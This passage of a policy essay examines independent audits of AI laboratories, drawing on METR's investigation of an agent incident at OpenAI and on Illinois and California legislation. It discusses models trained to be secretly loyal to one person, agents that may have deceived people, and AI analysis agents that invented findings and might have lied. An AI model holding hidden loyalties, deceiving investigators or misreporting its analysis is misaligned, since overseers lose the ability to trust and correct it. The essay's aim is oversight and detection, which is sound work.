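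OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers cannot check it themselves.

METR took no fee, so it avoided the usual objection that the client pays the auditor. But its investigators wrote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Anyone whose access depends on an invitation would face the same pressure, however honest they are. Financial auditors can at least expect that a company that dismisses them will have to hire a replacement.

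A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter suggested that the law should require such access for sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

### Proposals for deeper access

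The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller kind of investigation that METR has also proposed. Investigators would first establish basic facts, such as which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

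Investigators would need the reward code, the data and the checkpoints to trace behaviour to a particular run. If laboratories kept a complete training record for this purpose, an auditor could also use it to look for override.

An investigation of this kind begins after something has gone wrong, but a model that is secretly loyal to one person might behave well for years without an incident to investigate. Testers would need more than a right to query the finished model, because routine access to training data is probably more useful for finding a secret loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggested.

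The search also has to include private runs, which a right to examine only released models would leave out.

### Would auditors leak secrets?

A laboratory's training records may be its most valuable property. An auditor who gave the data list and reward code to a competitor could save it years of work, and stolen weights could help criminals or a hostile government. Confidential information could also spread because audit firms serve several clients and their staff change jobs.

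The Illinois law lets developers require the auditor to work on their premises, forbid copying and restrict notes. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and saw raw transcripts that the public will never see, so investigators can examine records closely without publishing them.

These restrictions could weaken the audit, though. If a laboratory doesn't let its auditor keep any working papers, no inspector can later check whether the auditor did the work. In California, AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years, which would be hard for an auditor who can't take documents off site.

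The laboratory could store the working papers in a sealed archive while the auditor keeps digital fingerprints of them. An inspector could read the papers on site, then use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had changed them. The laboratory could still destroy the archive, but the inspector would notice.

### Who would pay, and who is qualified?

METR's investigators used about $400,000 of computing on OpenAI's models in six days, and OpenAI did not charge them for it. At the same rate, an investigation of 60 working days would use about $4 million of computing, excluding salaries. That would be 0.8% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and a much smaller share for the largest laboratories. Repeating segments of training would cost more, but an auditor can do a lot without it.

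Auditors may find expertise harder to get than money. They need people who understand large training runs, and most such people work for the laboratories or left recently. Independence rules worsen the shortage by excluding the former employees who know a laboratory's systems best. California's 12-month limit seems a reasonable compromise, since it applies only to people who had material responsibility for what the auditor is examining.

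AI can do some of the work. METR says its investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI agents, which read the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents also made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the analysis by hand, but often had to rely on it.

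The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also points this out. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. An auditor investigating a laboratory's leaders would also have to worry that they had influenced the model she used. She could instead run an openly available model on isolated machines in the laboratory's building, though it would probably be less capable. She could also plant false entries in the records to see whether the model found them.

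### Is there a standard of proper training?

Accountants have detailed rules on when to record a sale, but there are no comparable rules on how to write reward code or choose training data. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but existing auditing standards were written for financial accounts. The software industry group BSA argued that California's framework for verifiers was premature, partly because the state has no general requirement for private companies to undergo AI audits and hasn't decided which uses of AI need them.

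This is a strong objection to any audit that claims to certify a model as properly trained. It is weaker against tests for override, which mostly don't depend on a theory of good training. An auditor can show that 1,200 examples were added without approval, or that a run is missing from the list, without deciding what a model's values should be. She can also compare the training with the laboratory's own published rules, as Redwood Research did when Anthropic's reward code read the chain of thought.

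But a laboratory's leaders write those rules. Under the Illinois law, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why, so a leader who doesn't like a rule may be able to remove it. Common minimum rules would help, such as a ban on undisclosed loyalty to any person and a requirement that two people approve every change to the reward code. SB 813's working groups could draft some of these. However, the groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who may prefer rules their employers already meet.

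### What if the leaders control the auditor's access?

The most serious objection is that the people the tests are meant to catch also decide what the auditor sees. A chief executive could choose a friendly auditor, define the scope narrowly, and have a loyal engineer prepare the data. The resulting clean report might do more harm than no report, since outsiders would trust it.

Financial auditing has never fully solved this problem, but it has made interference harder. A law on AI audits could copy its main features. Independent directors or a regulator would choose the auditor, and the auditor would have a duty to tell the regulator directly if anyone blocked access. The laboratory could not release its next model until the auditor had received the records or publicly explained why it had not received them. No arrangement in the table has all of these features.

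Independent directors would help only if they could resist the chief executive. If one person controls most of the votes, that person may be able to remove any director who appoints a troublesome auditor, so it would be safer for a regulator to make the appointment. But a government might also want a model that is secretly loyal to it, and then the regulator would be a poor choice. An auditor who suspected this would need someone else to tell, such as a legislature or a court.

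The delay on releases would also have drawbacks. A careless auditor could hold up a useful product for months, and a laboratory might give in to unreasonable demands to avoid that. A short deadline for a regulator or judge to settle disputes would reduce this danger. The delay would not affect a model that the leaders never intended to release, so the auditor would also need some power over internal use.

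An auditor can sometimes learn from a refusal, even when the laboratory's leader controls access to the records. If the laboratory provides records of 49 training runs and withholds the fiftieth, an auditor with an independent list of all 50 knows which run to investigate. Bills from an outside data centre or fingerprints she already holds could provide part of that list.
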